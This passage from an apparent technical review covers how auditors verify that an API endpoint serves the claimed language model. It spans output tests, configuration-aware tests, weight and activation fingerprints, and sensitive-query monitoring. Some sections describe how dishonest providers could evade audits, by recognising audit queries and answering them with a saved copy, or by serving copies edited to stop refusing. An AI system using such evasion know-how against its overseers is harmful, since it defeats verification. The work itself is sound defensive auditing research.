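At Bruckner's error rate of 7.3%, nearly nine in ten flags are wrong if 1% of endpoints serve a substitute model. If 5% of 1,000 endpoints do, the check catches about 46 of the 50 swapped endpoints (92.7%) and wrongly flags about 69 of the other 950 (7.3%), so about 40% of the flags are right. When a check misses swapped endpoints and wrongly flags others at the same rate, a flag is more likely right than wrong only if the share of swapped endpoints exceeds that rate, here 7.3%.

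If the errors were independent, checking the flagged endpoints again would flag 43 of the 46 swapped endpoints and only 5 of the 69 honest ones, so about 90% of the repeated flags would be correct. But an honest host with an unusual configuration will probably fail both times, so the auditor needs a different kind of evidence for the second check. In *Forty Questions*, for example, the token bills confirmed what the one-word answers had suggested about Llama 4 Maverick.

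The 40% figure is probably optimistic. Bruckner's impostors were other models in OpenRouter's catalogue, not near copies made to deceive. If the check caught only half of such copies, it would flag 25 of the 50 swapped endpoints along with the same 69 honest ones, and 27% of the flags would be right.

### Honest changes that look like substitution

Many false accusations arise because the null hypothesis is usually stricter than the provider's claim. It requires the endpoint to run the right model in the same configuration as the reference. A host may legitimately add a system prompt or turn off reasoning. Hu and colleagues found that even a modest change in temperature can shift a model's answers as much as switching to a sibling model.

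Miao and colleagues applied up to 26 configuration changes to endpoints that still served the right model, to measure the effect on audits. The results were hard to predict. After minor changes, such as adding a neutral system prompt or shortening the maximum answer, Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of the audits, while GPT-6 Sol, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek Flash often failed. After moderate changes, such as asking for answers in lower case, DeepSeek Flash passed at most 1% of audits, yet it passed every time under some changes that Miao and colleagues classed as large.

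Such changes are common. *Forty Questions* reports that of 15 hosts of DeepSeek V4 Flash, 11 ran it with reasoning on nearly every call, three never did, and one did on 38% of calls. Nineteen endpoints in the audit billed for more input tokens than other hosts of the same model did for the same message, which suggests added instructions or a different message format. Fifteen of these still matched the claimed model. The report also cites AgentProv, a study in which an injected prompt made the MMD test reject genuine models 67% of the time and the rank-based test reject them 53% of the time.

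Collecting more answers makes this problem worse. Suppose the reference picks "blue" 60% of the time, while an honest host running the same model with an extra system prompt picks it 65% of the time. With 50 answers from each, a test at the 5% level would reject the host about 8% of the time. With 1,000 answers from each, it would reject the host 64% of the time, and with 5,000, almost always. The test correctly detects that the two distributions differ, but the difference comes from the system prompt, and the auditor wanted to know whether the model had changed.

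*CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an output check could work by tolerating small differences. It looked at services that run coding agents, where the provider controls the sampling settings, the reasoning mode and the system prompt. The tests covered nine configurations of the open model Qwen3.5-27B that a provider might reasonably use, including its official settings with and without reasoning, several system prompts and an official 8-bit version. They also covered three derivatives: a 4-bit version, a copy with an edit designed to preserve its behaviour, and a copy edited to stop refusing requests.

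Lu and colleagues then measured how far the agent's behaviour moved from the default, relative to its ordinary variation. Three of the honest configurations had median separations between 4.6 and 13.5, while the three derivatives had separations between 1.7 and 3.1. Any tolerance wide enough to accept those honest configurations would also accept the derivatives. The smallest tolerance that kept false accusations within 5% in every configuration caught none of the three derivatives and only 26.3% of all substitutes.

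This result is serious for a safety auditor because, on coding tasks, the copy that no longer refuses harmful requests behaved more like the audited model than the audited model itself did in some of its permitted settings.

### Authorised configurations as part of the claim

Lu and colleagues solve this by changing the null hypothesis. In their method, CertClaim, the provider claims to serve a particular model in one of a list of configurations, and the auditor rejects the claim only if the evidence rules out all of them. *API-TAIL* (2026) likewise argues that comparing an endpoint with a single reference deployment confuses legitimate configuration choices with model substitution.

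The procedure has four steps:

1. The auditor lists the authorised configurations, using sources such as the developer's documentation.
2. The auditor runs the claimed model on coding tasks in each configuration and records several kinds of evidence.
3. The auditor gives the service fresh tasks of the same kind and calculates p-values against each configuration separately.
4. The auditor combines the evidence within each configuration and rejects the claim only if every combined p-value is at most 5%.

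Some of the evidence comes from the agent's work, such as the order in which it inspects, edits and tests files, how many calls it makes, and which numbers it lists when asked for about 300 integers. The rest comes from probes outside the coding session, which for open models include a rank-based test against the claimed weights.

The order in which the auditor combines the evidence matters. Suppose there are two configurations and two kinds of evidence, with these p-values:

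| Configuration | Agent's behaviour | Separate probes | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.60 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Reasoning off | 0.002 | 0.40 | 0.004 |

The combined value is twice the smaller p-value, since two kinds of evidence give two chances to reject by accident. Both combined values are below 5%, so the auditor rejects the claim. Both kinds of evidence have to fit the same configuration, because no honest service has reasoning both on and off. If the auditor matched each kind to a configuration separately, the behaviour would fit "reasoning on" (0.60), the probes would fit "reasoning off" (0.40), and the service would pass.

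The new null hypothesis sharply reduced false accusations. With the same evidence, the test wrongly rejected 68.6% of honest audits of Qwen3.5-27B when it used only the default configuration, and 1.4% when it used all nine configurations. For the other seven models in the study, the rates fell from 5.6–86.8% to 0–7.1%. Under the old null hypothesis, quadrupling the number of tasks raised the average false-accusation rate on the open models from 23.7% to 37.0% when the evidence came only from the agent's work. Under the new one, that rate never exceeded 3.9%.

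Lu and colleagues prove that the false-accusation rate stays within the chosen level for any number of tasks if the service uses one listed configuration throughout the audit and the calibration data represent that configuration. The DeepSeek host that reasoned on 38% of calls might not meet these conditions, even if it always served the right weights.

The list has to be explicit because a method can be robust to the changes its designers expected and still fail under another. Fang and colleagues tested their method under six configurations and found no false accusations in 30 trials. But when Lu and colleagues tried it on Qwen3.5-27B with the official reasoning settings, it wrongly rejected 67.5% of the audits.

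Existing tests improve when the auditor calibrates them on every configuration, but none works for every model. With this calibration, the MMD test separated all substitutes from honest services for five closed models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5.5. But for Qwen3.5-27B, the copy that doesn't refuse requests looked less suspicious than honest services (an AUC of 0.37, where guessing gives 0.5). The agent's behaviour revealed at most 17.5% of the 4-bit and behaviour-preserving copies of Qwen, even with four times the usual number of tasks. The separate probes revealed all of them without this increase.

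Across 18 combinations of model, agent software and task collection, CertClaim had an average AUC of 0.992. No earlier method averaged more than 0.77, and each one wrongly flagged honest providers too often in at least a third of the combinations it was tested on. With false flags held to 1%, CertClaim detected 97% of substitutes on average. At those rates, if 50 of 1,000 endpoints were swapped, an auditor would catch about 48 and wrongly flag about 10, so more than four in five flags would be correct.

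The method is weakest at detecting merged models, whose weights are an average of the claimed model's and a sibling's. Lu and colleagues blended Devstral, a coding model from the French company Mistral, with its predecessor. When the predecessor made up a quarter of the blend or less, the rank-based probes caught at most 8.3% of the copies, however many probes they used. Such a blend changes the agent's behaviour less than the authorised settings do. They also tested derivatives only of open models, since outsiders cannot edit the weights of closed ones. The perfect scores for GPT and Claude models therefore show that the method can tell one released model from another, but not whether it could detect a developer quietly fine-tuning its own model.

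The result also depends on who writes the list of authorised configurations. Lu and colleagues authorised the official 8-bit version of Qwen3.5-27B but treated the official 4-bit version as a substitute, although the same developer released both. Adding the 4-bit version to the list would keep hosts that use it from failing the test, but the test could no longer catch a host that quietly switched to it to save money. After a safety audit, the natural list is the configurations the auditor examined. A provider that later changed the system prompt might fail the test even if the weights hadn't changed, and the auditor would have good reason to re-examine the model because the findings may not hold under the new prompt.

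## Can weights or internal activations confirm a match?

Output checks are weakest against models closely derived from the audited one, such as merged models and copies that no longer refuse requests. An auditor who can read the weights should do better, because every such change alters some of the numbers in the file. If the served file has the same hash as the audited one, the weights are identical. If the hashes differ, the provider may have fine-tuned the model, but it may also have re-saved the weights at another precision, quantized them or rearranged them to suit its hardware. To tell these apart, the auditor has to measure how the two sets of weights differ. Both checks assume that the provider hands over the weights it serves, which the auditor can't confirm from the file alone.

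### Swapping two hidden units

Subtracting one set of weights from the other can be misleading, because reordering a network's hidden (intermediate) units leaves its answers unchanged. For example, a network might have two inputs, two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies the inputs by its incoming weights, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero. It then multiplies the total by its outgoing weight, and the network adds the two units' results to produce the output.

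| Hidden unit | Incoming weights | Outgoing weight | Total for inputs (1, 2) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| B | −2, 3 | 5 | 4 | 20 |

Unit A contributes 6 and unit B contributes 20, so the output is 26. If we store unit B first and move each unit's incoming and outgoing weights with it, the order of the contributions changes to 20 and 6, but the output is still 26.

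The stored weights, however, have changed from (4, 1, −2, 3, 1, 5) to (−2, 3, 4, 1, 5, 1). The distance between the two lists is √112, or about 10.6, which is more than the norm of either list (about 7.5). Their cosine similarity is zero, about what one would expect from two unrelated networks. Changing B's outgoing weight from 5 to −5 in the original file moves the list by only 10, but the output falls from 26 to −14. The raw distance is therefore larger for the harmless change than for the harmful one.

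Ten hidden units can be arranged in about 3.6 million orders, and a layer of a language model has thousands of units. In *SELF*, Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025) reordered the internal dimensions of OPT-1.3B, an older open model from Meta. The absolute differences between the original and reordered weights added up to about 2.7 million for one type of weight alone, but none of the model's output scores on a short test input changed by more than 0.0001.

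### Attention weights and their singular values

Attention layers, which let a model draw on earlier words in a text, allow even more freedom. Each layer has several attention heads. In each head, a value matrix W_v turns the information about each word into a short list of numbers, and an output matrix W_o later converts a weighted average of these lists back into the model's main format. Choose any invertible matrix C, then replace W_v with CW_v and W_o with W_oC⁻¹. The two changes cancel:

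(W_oC⁻¹)(CW_v) = W_oW_v.

In the simplest case, C is the number 2. A value weight of 3 becomes 6 and an output weight of 4 becomes 2, so their product is still 12. A larger matrix C can mix all the numbers within a head, and then reordering them won't restore the original weights.

*Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) therefore builds a fingerprint, GhostSpec, from the product of the two matrices. It does the same with the query and key matrices, which determine how much attention each word receives. The method computes each product's singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs along its main directions. It keeps the largest values, rescales them to run from 0 to 1, and averages the squared differences between two models. If the models have different numbers of layers, an algorithm finds the best pairing of layers, with a penalty for each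 layer it skips. A formula then converts the resulting distance into a similarity score.

On 55 pairs of models, GhostSpec separated related from unrelated models almost perfectly, although Wang and colleagues chose the cut-off using the same pairs. Llama 2 7B scored 0.00 against an unrelated Qwen model and 0.50 against an unrelated OPT model. It scored 0.9761 against a copy of itself that differed only in how the weights were arranged. But it also scored 0.9760 against Vicuna, a fine-tuned version, and 0.9761 against a version to which other developers had added components.

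This is partly because the final formula flattens small differences and appears to have a maximum score of 0.9761. The underlying distances might separate Vicuna from the exact copy, but Vicuna's distance would still be less than 1% of the distance at which the score drops to one half.

Two matrices can also have the same singular values, and therefore the same fingerprint, but compute different functions. For example, a matrix that triples the first input and leaves the second unchanged has singular values of 3 and 1, and so does a matrix that triples the second and leaves the first unchanged. Comparing the full product W_oW_v would reveal the difference.

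SELF combines singular values with eigenvalues, a related set of numbers that these rearrangements also leave unchanged. It uses only the query and key weights of the first eight layers, and measures the distance between two models by adding up the absolute differences between their fingerprints. Zhang and colleagues count two models as related if this distance is below 24.

| Model compared with its base | SELF distance |
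|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4-bit copy | 0.0041 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 8-bit copy | 0.0041 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.6330 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, abliterated | 0.6330 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 20.98 |
| Llama 2 7B, 4-bit copy | 0.0156 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.8223 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 12.66 |

The closest unrelated model, Mistral 7B, was 34.5 from Llama 2, so the threshold of 24 works well for tracing ancestry. An auditor could try a much stricter threshold of 0.1, which would accept all the quantized and rearranged copies that Zhang and colleagues tested and reject every fine-tuned version, the closest of which was 0.46 from its base. They did not test SELF for this purpose. The 4-bit and 8-bit copies also have the same distance, which is odd because 4-bit rounding discards much more. The measurement may not have captured all of the rounding.

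The abliterated model is a more serious problem for a strict cut-off. To four decimal places, it is as far from the base model as the ordinary Instruct version is. Somebody probably made it from the Instruct version by editing weights that SELF doesn't use, since abliteration usually doesn't change the query and key matrices. If so, an auditor who had examined the Instruct version would measure a SELF distance of about zero between that version and a copy that no longer refuses harmful requests.

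### A statistical test of ancestry

In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) calculate how likely a resemblance between two models would be if they had started training from independent random weights. Under this null hypothesis, two models count as independent even if their developers used the same training data or trained one on the other's answers.

The test relies on the symmetry between hidden units. Before training, developers set a network's weights to random numbers, so every order of the units is equally likely. Ordinary training treats all units alike, so it doesn't change this. Unit 400 of one model therefore has no special connection to unit 400 of an unrelated model. In a fine-tuned copy, however, unit 400 started out as unit 400 of the original and probably still resembles it.

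The calculation has three steps:

1. In one layer, measure the cosine similarity between every hidden unit of the first model and every hidden unit of the second. Pair the units one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
2. Check whether paired units hold the same positions, using Spearman's rank correlation, r = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (h(h² − 1)). Here h is the number of units and dᵢ is the difference in position between the two units of pair i.
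3. Convert r into a p-value, and combine the p-values of all the layers.

Suppose a layer has five units, and units 1 to 5 of one model pair with units 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4 of the other. The squared differences add up to 2, so r is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. If they pair with units 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2 instead, the squared differences add up to 26 and r is −0.3. Real layers have thousands of units, so even a moderate correlation would be extremely unlikely to arise by chance.

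Zhu and colleagues applied the test to all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture as Llama 7B. It identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values as low as 10⁻³⁰⁸, about the smallest number that the usual computer format can store. One of the related models was Llemma, whose developers had trained Llama 2 on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used in its original training.

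Reordering the hidden units after fine-tuning defeats this version of the test, because related units no longer hold the same positions. Zhu and colleagues get around this by pairing the two models' units twice. In most current language models, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights and multiplies their results. Anyone who moves a unit has to move both sets together, or the model's answers will change. If a provider has moved unit 1 to position 3, pairing the units by either result links 1 with 3. In unrelated models, the two pairings don't match.

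They have no proof that this second version gives valid p-values, but its results behaved like p-values on the 141 unrelated pairs and were extremely small for every related pair. It still identified a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 after they replaced any one of its 32 feed-forward layers (which contain the hidden units) with a wider one trained from scratch. They also trained two models with the same method and data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. The second version did not wrongly match these models despite their similar training, giving p-values between 0.03 and 0.81 at four stages of training.

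The null hypothesis here, however, is that the models are unrelated, which is the reverse of what an audit needs. In the output tests, the null hypothesis was that the endpoint and the reference were the same, so a small p-value counted against the provider. Here a small p-value shows that the models are related, which is true of the audited checkpoint and of everything made from it. A smaller p-value also doesn't mean a closer match. When Zhu and colleagues compared Vicuna and CodeLlama with Llama 2, both gave the lowest p-value the computer could store, although CodeLlama's further training used over a thousand times as much text as Vicuna's.

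### Comparing activations

An auditor can also run both models on the same inputs and compare their activations, the numbers that each layer computes along the way. The usual measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let X be a table with one row for each input and one column for each hidden unit of the first model, and let Y be the same for the second model. The product K = XXᵀ records how similar each pair of inputs is inside the first model, and L = YYᵀ does so for the second. Then

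CKA = tr(KHLH) / √(tr(KHKH) × tr(LHLH)),

where H subtracts the averages and tr adds up the numbers on a table's diagonal. The result runs from 0 to 1.

Reordering the hidden units doesn't affect CKA. If the matrix P reorders the units, then (XP)(XP)ᵀ = XPPᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. The two models can also have different numbers of units. With one unit each, CKA is the squared correlation between the two units' activations. If three inputs give −1, 0 and 1 in one model, CKA is 1 when they give −2, 0 and 2 in the other, and 0.25 when they give −1, 1 and 0.

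REEF, a method from 2025, uses CKA to trace models derived from another model. As Tang, Wu and colleagues describe it in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), REEF runs 200 questions through both models, takes the layer 18 activations at the last token of each question, and treats a CKA below 0.5 as a sign that the models are unrelated. When they retested it on 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs of models, it classified every pair as related.

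Unrelated models can get high CKA scores for two reasons. First, with few inputs and many hidden units, the standard formula gives high scores even to pure noise. Two tables of random numbers with 200 rows and 8,192 columns had a CKA of 0.976, because each random row resembles only itself, so the diagonals dominate both similarity tables. A corrected formula lowered this to 0.001. Second, even with the correction, seven unrelated language models scored between 0.61 and 0.80 against one another. The same architectures with random weights averaged 0.46, which suggests that training on similar text makes models' activations more alike.

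REEF's scores also depend heavily on the choice of inputs. When Zhang and colleagues compared Llama 2 with seven unrelated models, the scores were between 0.19 and 0.24 on a set of factual questions and between 0.59 and 0.68 on sentences from another dataset. Tang and colleagues, using mostly newer models, got scores above 0.5 for all their unrelated pairs on the same factual questions. A fixed cut-off of 0.5 is therefore unreliable even for REEF's intended purpose.

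CKA can also score unrelated models higher than related ones. In *FNF*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) measured a CKA of 0.91 between Llama 3 8B and ChatGLM2-6B, and 0.86 between a Qwen model and GLM4-9B, although neither pair is related. Mistral 7B and Solar 10.7B scored only 0.32, even though Solar's developers made it from Mistral's weights by adding layers.

An alternative, FNF, looks for groups of units that tend to be active together and checks whether the activity of a group in one model correlates with that of a group in the other when both process the same text. The score is the highest correlation between any two groups. Mistral and Solar, which are related, scored 0.57, while Llama 3 and ChatGLM2, which are not, scored 0.32. The gap can be smaller, since two Qwen models of different sizes scored only 0.46.

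### High similarity with different behaviour

A high CKA doesn't guarantee similar behaviour even when two models really are related, because large variations in activations dominate the score. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated features, with variances of 100 and 1, and a provider deletes the smaller one. CKA between the original and the edited layer is then

100² / √((100² + 1²) × 100²) = 0.99995.

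If the smaller feature determined whether the model refused a request, the refusals would be gone but the score would hardly have moved. A provider could also add a third feature with a variance of 100 that no later layer uses. The model's answers would stay the same, but CKA would fall to about 0.71. An auditor can reduce the risk of missing a change like the lost refusals by choosing inputs on which the feature varies a lot, such as a mixture of harmful and harmless requests, but has to know which behaviour to look for.

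Real models can also behave differently despite shared ancestry. Zhu and colleagues compared models' next-token predictions and found that CodeLlama differed more from its parent, Llama 2, than two independently trained models differed from each other.

Models that share no weights can also score as more alike than a fine-tuned model and its base. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) gives models 250 short prompts and converts the activations near the last layer into a list of the 20 most likely next tokens. The score is the number of tokens two lists share, divided by the number of distinct tokens across both. Two lists with 15 tokens in common would score 15/25, or 0.6. Models that shared training data but no weights averaged 0.48, while fine-tuned models and their documented bases averaged 0.39. The paper therefore recommends using the score to narrow down a list of possible ancestors,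 not as proof of a particular one.

TokenPrint would also have trouble telling a quantized copy from a retrained one. Three quantized copies of two models scored between 0.82 and 0.92 against their originals, with 4-bit copies at the lower end. The Instruct version of Qwen2.5-32B, which was trained further, scored 0.81 against the original.

### Cisco's Model Provenance Kit

Companies can already check a model's ancestry with ready-made software. In April 2026 the network equipment company Cisco released the Model Provenance Kit, a free tool that compares two language models whose weights anyone can download. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) explains that the tool is needed because businesses rarely record how they alter the models they take from public repositories, so they may not be able to confirm what they are running.

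According to Cisco, the kit first runs a quick comparison of the models' architectures. If that is inconclusive, it examines the weights. Its checks include comparing weights directly and analyzing the normalization layers (which keep activations within a suitable range) and the geometry of the table that represents each token as numbers. It combines the results into a single score indicating whether two models share an origin or training lineage. Cisco also publishes a library of ready-made fingerprints, so users can check a model against known base models without downloading all of them.

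SC Media's *Cisco releases open-source 'DNA test for AI models'* reports that Cisco's researchers use that phrase for the kit. The comparison fits because a DNA test can show that two people are related without showing that they would behave alike. In a separate paper, Cisco studies whether ancestry remains detectable in Nvidia's Nemotron models. Nvidia built some of these on Alibaba's Qwen weights and others on Meta's Llama weights or its own. Detecting ancestry is useful to a customer who wants to know where a model came from.

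### Matches between an audited model and its derivatives

Most of these methods are meant to help developers prove that somebody has copied their model. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a model's identity as whether it derives from the owner's model, and lists fine-tuning, quantization and distillation among the changes that a good fingerprint should survive. A thief would probably fine-tune a stolen model, so a method that failed to recognise the result would be of little use. An auditor has nearly the opposite need, to tell a fine-tuned model from the original, because fine-tuning can undo the property that the audit established.

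The published scores show that the two purposes conflict badly. The table includes TrFP, which Tang and colleagues propose in place of REEF. TrFP measures how much each layer changes the activations it receives.

| Method | Copy with rearranged or quantized weights | Fine-tuned model | Unrelated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GhostSpec (similarity) | 0.9761 | 0.9532–0.9760 | 0.00–0.50 |
| TrFP (similarity) | 0.83–0.92 quantized; about 0.997 rearranged | 0.9993–0.9999 | 0.25 on average |
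| TokenPrint (similarity) | 0.82–0.92 | 0.81 for one Instruct version | 0.22 on average |
| SELF (distance) | 0.004–0.026 | 0.46–21 | 34.5 or more |

With TrFP, the quantized copies score lower than models that developers had trained on up to 700 billion additional tokens. The comparison is rough because the two groups have different source models, but any cut-off that accepted these quantized copies would also accept all the fine-tuned models. TrFP's main result is that it recognised all 98 pairs of related models in the test that REEF failed, and wrongly accepted none of the 672 unrelated pairs. That is a perfect result for a developer looking for stolen models, but most of the 98 pairs involved fine-tuned, merged or distilled models, and an auditor using the same rule would wrongly accept all of them.

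A low score is more informative than a high one. If the provider's file shows no sign of common ancestry with the audited checkpoint, the provider has almost certainly substituted another model, unless the file was deliberately disguised. A high score rules out an unrelated substitute, such as the Gemma model that one host sold as Llama 4 Maverick, but it doesn't rule out an older snapshot of the audited model, a fine-tuned version or a copy with its refusals removed.

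An auditor who holds both sets of weights can do better than an ancestry score by trying to repeat or reverse the provider's conversion. If the provider claims to have quantized the audited checkpoint, the auditor can quantize it with the same software and settings and compare the two files number by number. If the provider has reordered the hidden units, the auditor can pair them up as Zhu and colleagues do, restore the original order and subtract one set of weights from the other. In the small network above, this would reduce the distance from 10.6 to zero. For attention layers, the auditor can compare the whole product W_oW_v instead of its singular values. If the provider did nothing else, only rounding errors should remain.

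A larger remainder shows that someone has changed the model in some other way, but its size is a poor guide to how much the change matters. Rounding every weight to four bits changes nearly all of them but may barely affect the model's answers. A small edit aimed at refusals, however, can remove the behaviour that the auditor tested.

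## Should the check tolerate small changes or react to them?

Some methods that read only outputs, like the ancestry tests, help an owner recognise altered copies of a stolen model. In *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested one such method, LLMPrint, on 463 further-trained and 230 quantized versions of open models, and counted each version it traced to its original as a success. An auditor would count most of those matches as errors. The table shows what a reported match with model A would mean to an owner and to an auditor.

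| Model behind the endpoint | Owner: does it come from A? | Auditor: is it A? |
|---|---|---|
| A, unchanged | Correct match | Correct match |
| A, fine-tuned | Correct match | False match |
| A, edited to stop refusing | Correct match | False match |
| A, quantized | Correct match | False match, unless the audit covered this version |
| An unrelated model | False match | False match |

LLMPrint looks for prompts on which the original model slightly prefers one token to another, and keeps all other tokens unlikely so that the preference will outlast further training. It sets its threshold using unrelated models, so a derivative passes if it shares clearly more of these preferences than unrelated models do. *From Bits to Beliefs* (Hong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a secret signature into the model. An error-correcting code lets the owner recover the signature even if fine-tuning,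 quantization or merging has changed some of the answers. Both methods are designed to tolerate changes to the model, whereas an auditor needs answers that change as soon as someone alters it.

### Sensitive samples for image classifiers

*VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) introduced fingerprints of this kind for customers who upload an image classifier to a cloud service. A dishonest service could report the hash of the original file while running a different one, so the customer can't rely on a hash. Instead, the customer can prepare a few images whose labels are likely to change if the weights do, record the original model's labels, and later send the images to the service.

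Let f(W, x) be the model's scores for an image x when its weights are W. If someone changes the weights by a small amount ΔW, the scores change by roughly (∂f/∂W)ΔW. The customer doesn't know ΔW in advance, so the method looks for the image with the largest derivatives:

v = argmaxₓ ‖∂f(W, x)/∂W‖², subject to ‖x − v₀‖ ≤ ε.

The squared norm adds up the squares of all the derivatives, v₀ is an ordinary image, and ε limits how far the new image can differ from it. In a model with a single weight, f = wx, the derivative with respect to w is x. Raising w from 2 to 2.1 moves the output by 0.1 if x is 1 and by 1 if x is 10, so larger inputs are more sensitive to the change. In a test on a single-layer network, the method did produce unusually bright images.

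One image is rarely enough, because any change to a weight leading out of an inactive hidden unit has no effect on the output. He et al. therefore picked sets of images that together activate as many units as possible. The table shows how often the label of at least one image changed when the service returned only the most likely label.

| Change to the model | 1 image | 2 images | 5 images |
|---|---|---|---|
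| Hidden trigger added to a face recogniser | 94.1% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Traffic-sign model retrained to misread stop signs | 87.7% | 99.97% | 100% |
| Weights compressed from 32 to 8 bits | 50.3% | 84.7% | 99.1% |

Two ordinary images would have caught the traffic-sign change only 10.6% of the time. There were no false alarms, because an unaltered classifier always gives the same image the same label. But He and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't tell a malicious change from a harmless update, so the customer has to prepare new images after every legitimate update.

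Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues (2022) designed *PublicCheck* so that any user could run such a check, even without access to the weights. The method converts an image into a compact code, alters the code until the classifier is about to change its label, turns the result back into an image, and discards images that look unnatural. Five queries caught every backdoored or compressed model in the main tests. With two queries, PublicCheck caught 98% of compressed models on one standard dataset, while VerIDeep's images caught about 84%. Wang and colleagues intended each query to be used only once and to be indistinguishable from normal traffic.

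### Sensitive prompts for language models

*ESF* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) allows for the randomness of a language model's answers by recording the 50 most likely first tokens of the original model's reply to each sensitive prompt. Any other first token counts as evidence of tampering. With one prompt, the hardest change to catch was 8-bit quantization of Qwen2.5-7B, which the method detected 43.4% of the time. With five prompts, it detected this change 99.4% of the time. Five independent prompts would have given about 94% (1 − 0.566⁵), but ESF picks prompts that differ as much as possible, so that they react to different changes.

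ESF raised no false alarms when the model sampled from at most 50 tokens. When the limit was 100, ESF wrongly flagged the model 11.2% of the time with one prompt and 2.8% with five. This is odd, because a rule that flags a model when any prompt fails should give more false alarms with five prompts than with one.

Hu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *RESF*, found a way to ignore one particular honest change, a different temperature. If the original model gives its possible answers with probabilities pᵢ, a new temperature changes them to

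qᵢ = pᵢ^β / Σⱼ pⱼ^β

for some number β. Suppose the original answers "yes" 60% of the time, "sure" 30% and "no" 10%. With β = 2, the shares become 78%, 20% and 2%. No temperature makes "sure" more common than "yes", so that result would indicate some other change. RESF estimates β from the answers and tests whether the shares fit. With five prompts it caught at least 96% of every kind of alteration tested, including 8-bit quantization, and wrongly flagged unaltered models at most 0.54% of the time. At that rate, a daily check would still raise about two false alarms a year.

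Both methods need the weights to design their prompts. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) does without them by looking for prompts on which two tokens are tied for first place. If the model's scores for the tokens are z₁ and z₂, the first is e^((z₁ − z₂)/T) times as likely as the second at temperature T. When the scores are tied, the tokens are equally likely. If a small change to the model then raises z₁ by 0.05, the first token's share of their combined probability rises from 50% to only 51% at a temperature of 1, but to 99.3% at a temperature of 0.01.

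The method, B3IT, finds such prompts by sending many short random inputs three times each at a temperature of zero and keeping those that don't get the same answer every time. Exact ties should be extremely rare, but rounding and small variations in the hardware's arithmetic make them common enough to find on about three quarters of commercial endpoints. When a model was fine-tuned for a single step on one example, B3IT distinguished it from the original with an AUC of 0.87. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

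Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, showing that the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion. The other seven are harder to interpret, because new graphics chips or server software can also break a tie. B3IT compares an endpoint only with its own past, so an auditor has to be sure that the endpoint was serving the audited model when monitoring began.

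### The Fingerprinting Paradox

A sensitive query is useful only if the provider answers it with the same model that ordinary users get. A provider that recognised the query could answer it with a saved copy of the audited model. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) argues that a query's sensitivity makes it easier to recognise.

Let Δ be the difference between the share of sensitive queries and the share of ordinary queries whose labels change when someone modifies the model. Hoque and colleagues prove that the best possible method of telling the two groups apart has a balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on each group, of at least

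(1 + Δ)/2.

The provider has the model, so it can also measure how sensitive a query is. If modifications change the labels of 50% of sensitive queries and 10% of ordinary ones, the difference, Δ, is 0.4, and the provider can in principle tell the two kinds of query apart with at least 70% accuracy, compared with 50% by guessing.

They tested five methods, including VerIDeep's and PublicCheck, on three types of image classifier and three datasets. For each of the nine combinations, they made 30 modified models through fine-tuning, backdoors, quantization and other changes. A provider that knew which method the auditor used could recognise the queries almost perfectly, with an average AUC of at least 0.989 for every method. The table shows the effect on three of the methods when the provider answers the recognised queries with the original model.

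| Queries | Labels changed, no filtering | Labels changed, with filtering | Queries needed for ten changed labels (95% probability), with filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerIDeep's method | 13.0% | 0.01% | 151,400 |
| PublicCheck | 29.4% | 0.38% | 4,082 |
| MiSentry, designed to be less conspicuous | 20.8% | 0.61% | 2,589 |
| Ordinary images | 7.1% | 7.0% | 221 |

Without filtering, about 50 PublicCheck queries would have been enough. With filtering, ordinary images are much more efficient than any of the sensitive ones. The provider detects queries less well if it doesn't know the method. When each method was tested with a detector trained on the other four, the detector recognised only 54% of PublicCheck's queries and 66% of MiSentry's, but at least 98% of the rest. With the least successful detector, trained only on MiSentry, the auditor needed 66 PublicCheck queries, still far fewer than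 221.

Hoque and colleagues tried two remedies. Tightening MiSentry's limits on unusual queries lowered the share of queries the provider recognised from 95% to 72%, but it also lowered the share of labels that changed from 27% to 18%. A new method, MAZE, kept its queries closer to ordinary images, and the provider recognised about 60% of them. But the queries MAZE altered were barely more sensitive than ordinary images (7.2% of labels changed), and it failed to alter about a quarter of its images.

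The experiments support a narrower conclusion than the title suggests. VerIDeep's images were among the easiest to recognise, even though they had the smallest sensitivity gap, for which the theorem guarantees a balanced accuracy of only 53%. Most of what exposed them was therefore a side effect of how VerIDeep makes images, which a better method might avoid. The experiments also covered only image classifiers that return a single label, but language models seem to have a similar problem. ESF's and RESF's prompts read like gibberish, and when Bai and colleagues made their prompts resemble normal sentences, the detection rate fell to 27.6% with one prompt and 93.4% with five.

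Ordinary queries are not a full solution either. The auditor needs 221 of them if a modification changes the labels of about 7% of ordinary images, but would need about 15,700 if it changed only 0.1%, as a carefully targeted edit might.

### Which changes are material

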